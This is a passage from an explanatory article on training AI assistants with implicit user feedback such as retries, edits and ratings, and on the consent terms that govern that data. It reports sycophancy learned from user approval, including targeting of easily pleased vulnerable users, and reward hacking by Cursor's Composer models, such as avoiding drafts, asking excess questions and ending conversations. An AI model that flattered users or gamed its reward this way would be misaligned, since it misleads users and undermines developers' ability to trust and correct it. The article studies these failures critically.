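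Williams and colleagues designed the users, so the experiments can't show how common such feedback is. In the therapy setting, they instructed the model that wrote the vulnerable users' descriptions to imply that the users were gullible or overdependent. Real conversations may contain weaker clues to vulnerability. The experiments do show that a model can learn to treat a small group differently, without anyone intending it, if that group's approval is easy to win.

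### Do retries and edits carry the same risk?

OpenAI's GPT-4o update used thumbs ratings and the Williams experiments used simulated ones, but neither involved retries or edits. Meta's hearts are also a kind of rating. How far these findings apply to retries and edits depends on whether those actions reward the same things as ratings do.

Retries probably favor flattery to some extent. Suppose people ask for an opinion of their business plan and regenerate 30% of critical answers but only 10% of flattering ones. By the formula for retry pairs from a single model, the reward model scores flattering answers $\log(0.3/0.1) = 1.1$ points higher, as if people preferred them 75% of the time. Nobody seems to have measured these rates. If they differ in this way, training on retries would teach models to flatter, based on the behavior of a much larger share of users than ever rate answers with a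 thumbs up or down.

The hack involving goodbyes could also take another form if every answer without a retry counts as good, because a policy could then raise its reward by ending conversations.

Edits should reward flattery less, because people mostly edit text they intend to use. The tenant, for example, has no reason to leave in a compliment to themselves when editing an email to Ms Okafor. But people who ask for advice rarely edit the reply, so the edit data would contain almost no advice, which is where sycophancy does the most harm.

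The risk with edits is closer to what happened with Composer. If a writing assistant loses reward for every word the user changes, it can avoid this by writing a two-line email or by asking five questions instead of producing a draft. A developer could penalize missing drafts, as Cursor penalized broken tool calls, but only after noticing the gap in the reward.

OpenAI's point about short-term feedback applies to both signals, especially retries, which often come within seconds of an answer. Short-term signals can still be consistent with later behaviour, as when Chai improved retention by training on retry labels. But neither Chai nor Meta measured whether users benefited.

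### Is what users keep good for them?

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor acknowledge that training on live users gives a model more to exploit, since every step between a user's action and the reward can contain a mistake. But they argue that cheating is also harder to hide, because real users are trying to get something done and object when it doesn't work, whereas a model that cheats in a simulated task just gets a higher score. They conclude that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model, and that each hack reveals a mistake they can fix.

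The argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, and both of Composer's hacks arose because it did not. People whose tasks ended in a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but the training system had discarded those examples. Cursor caught the excess of questions by watching a separate statistic, as the problem did not show up in the reward.

The GPT-4o episode gives each side some support. Within a weekend of the full release, OpenAI could see from usage and user feedback that something was wrong, which its benchmarks had not detected. But the smaller group of users in the A/B test had responded well to the update. The problem came to light only after the update had reached everyone, through users' complaints rather than the measures OpenAI was optimising.

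Reward hacking can still occur when automatic checks replace user feedback. Cursor trained a later model, Composer 2.5, on 25 times as many synthetic coding tasks as Composer 2, and reports that the tasks led to unexpected reward hacking as the model became more capable. While training Composer 2, the company had also seen the model start leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments.

There is also a case for trusting users over experts. Han and colleagues point out that paid annotators follow guidelines that may not reflect what ordinary people want from an assistant. OpenAI's testers were right about GPT-4o, but a company rarely learns when its experts wrongly reject an update. But "what users want" can mean what pleases them now or what they would endorse later with full information, and logs mostly record the first.

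How well users' reactions reflect the quality of a model's work depends on the task. Users react the same day to code that crashes, so Cursor's reply is most convincing there. It is weaker for a security flaw that nobody finds for a year, and weaker still for a failure the user can't see, such as the cancelled flights in Kongsilp's simulation. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as models take on longer jobs, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That seems right for faults that show when the program runs. But the typical task in Cursor's benchmark already changes 181 lines of code, and programmers may read less of each change as changes grow. An edit that persists could then reflect the user's trust in the model more than the quality of the code.

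### Consent

People who retry or edit an answer usually don't intend to train a model. Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has used interactions from its individual Copilot plans (Free, Pro and Pro+) for training unless the user opts out. The data can include the outputs people accept or modify, their prompts, the code around the cursor, file names and thumbs ratings. GitHub excludes private repositories "at rest", but code from one can still enter the training data if the owner uses Copilot on it. GitHub may share the data with Microsoft, its parent company, but not with outside model providers. It says training on interactions from Microsoft employees had already raised acceptance rates in several programming languages, but gives no figures.

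Cursor may train on prompts, code and editor actions when a setting called Privacy Mode is off, but does not train on customer data when it is on, according to the company's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, found the same wording in September 2026, after the sale to SpaceX. Users still have to trust that Cursor follows this rule internally. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that engineers discovered a potential problem while Cursor was developing an AI agent for SpaceX.

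Consent rules also affect whose preferences a model learns. GitHub excludes customers on its Business and Enterprise plans, so the data will underrepresent people who write code for an employer, other than Microsoft's and GitHub's own staff. The data also omits the preferences of anyone who opts out.
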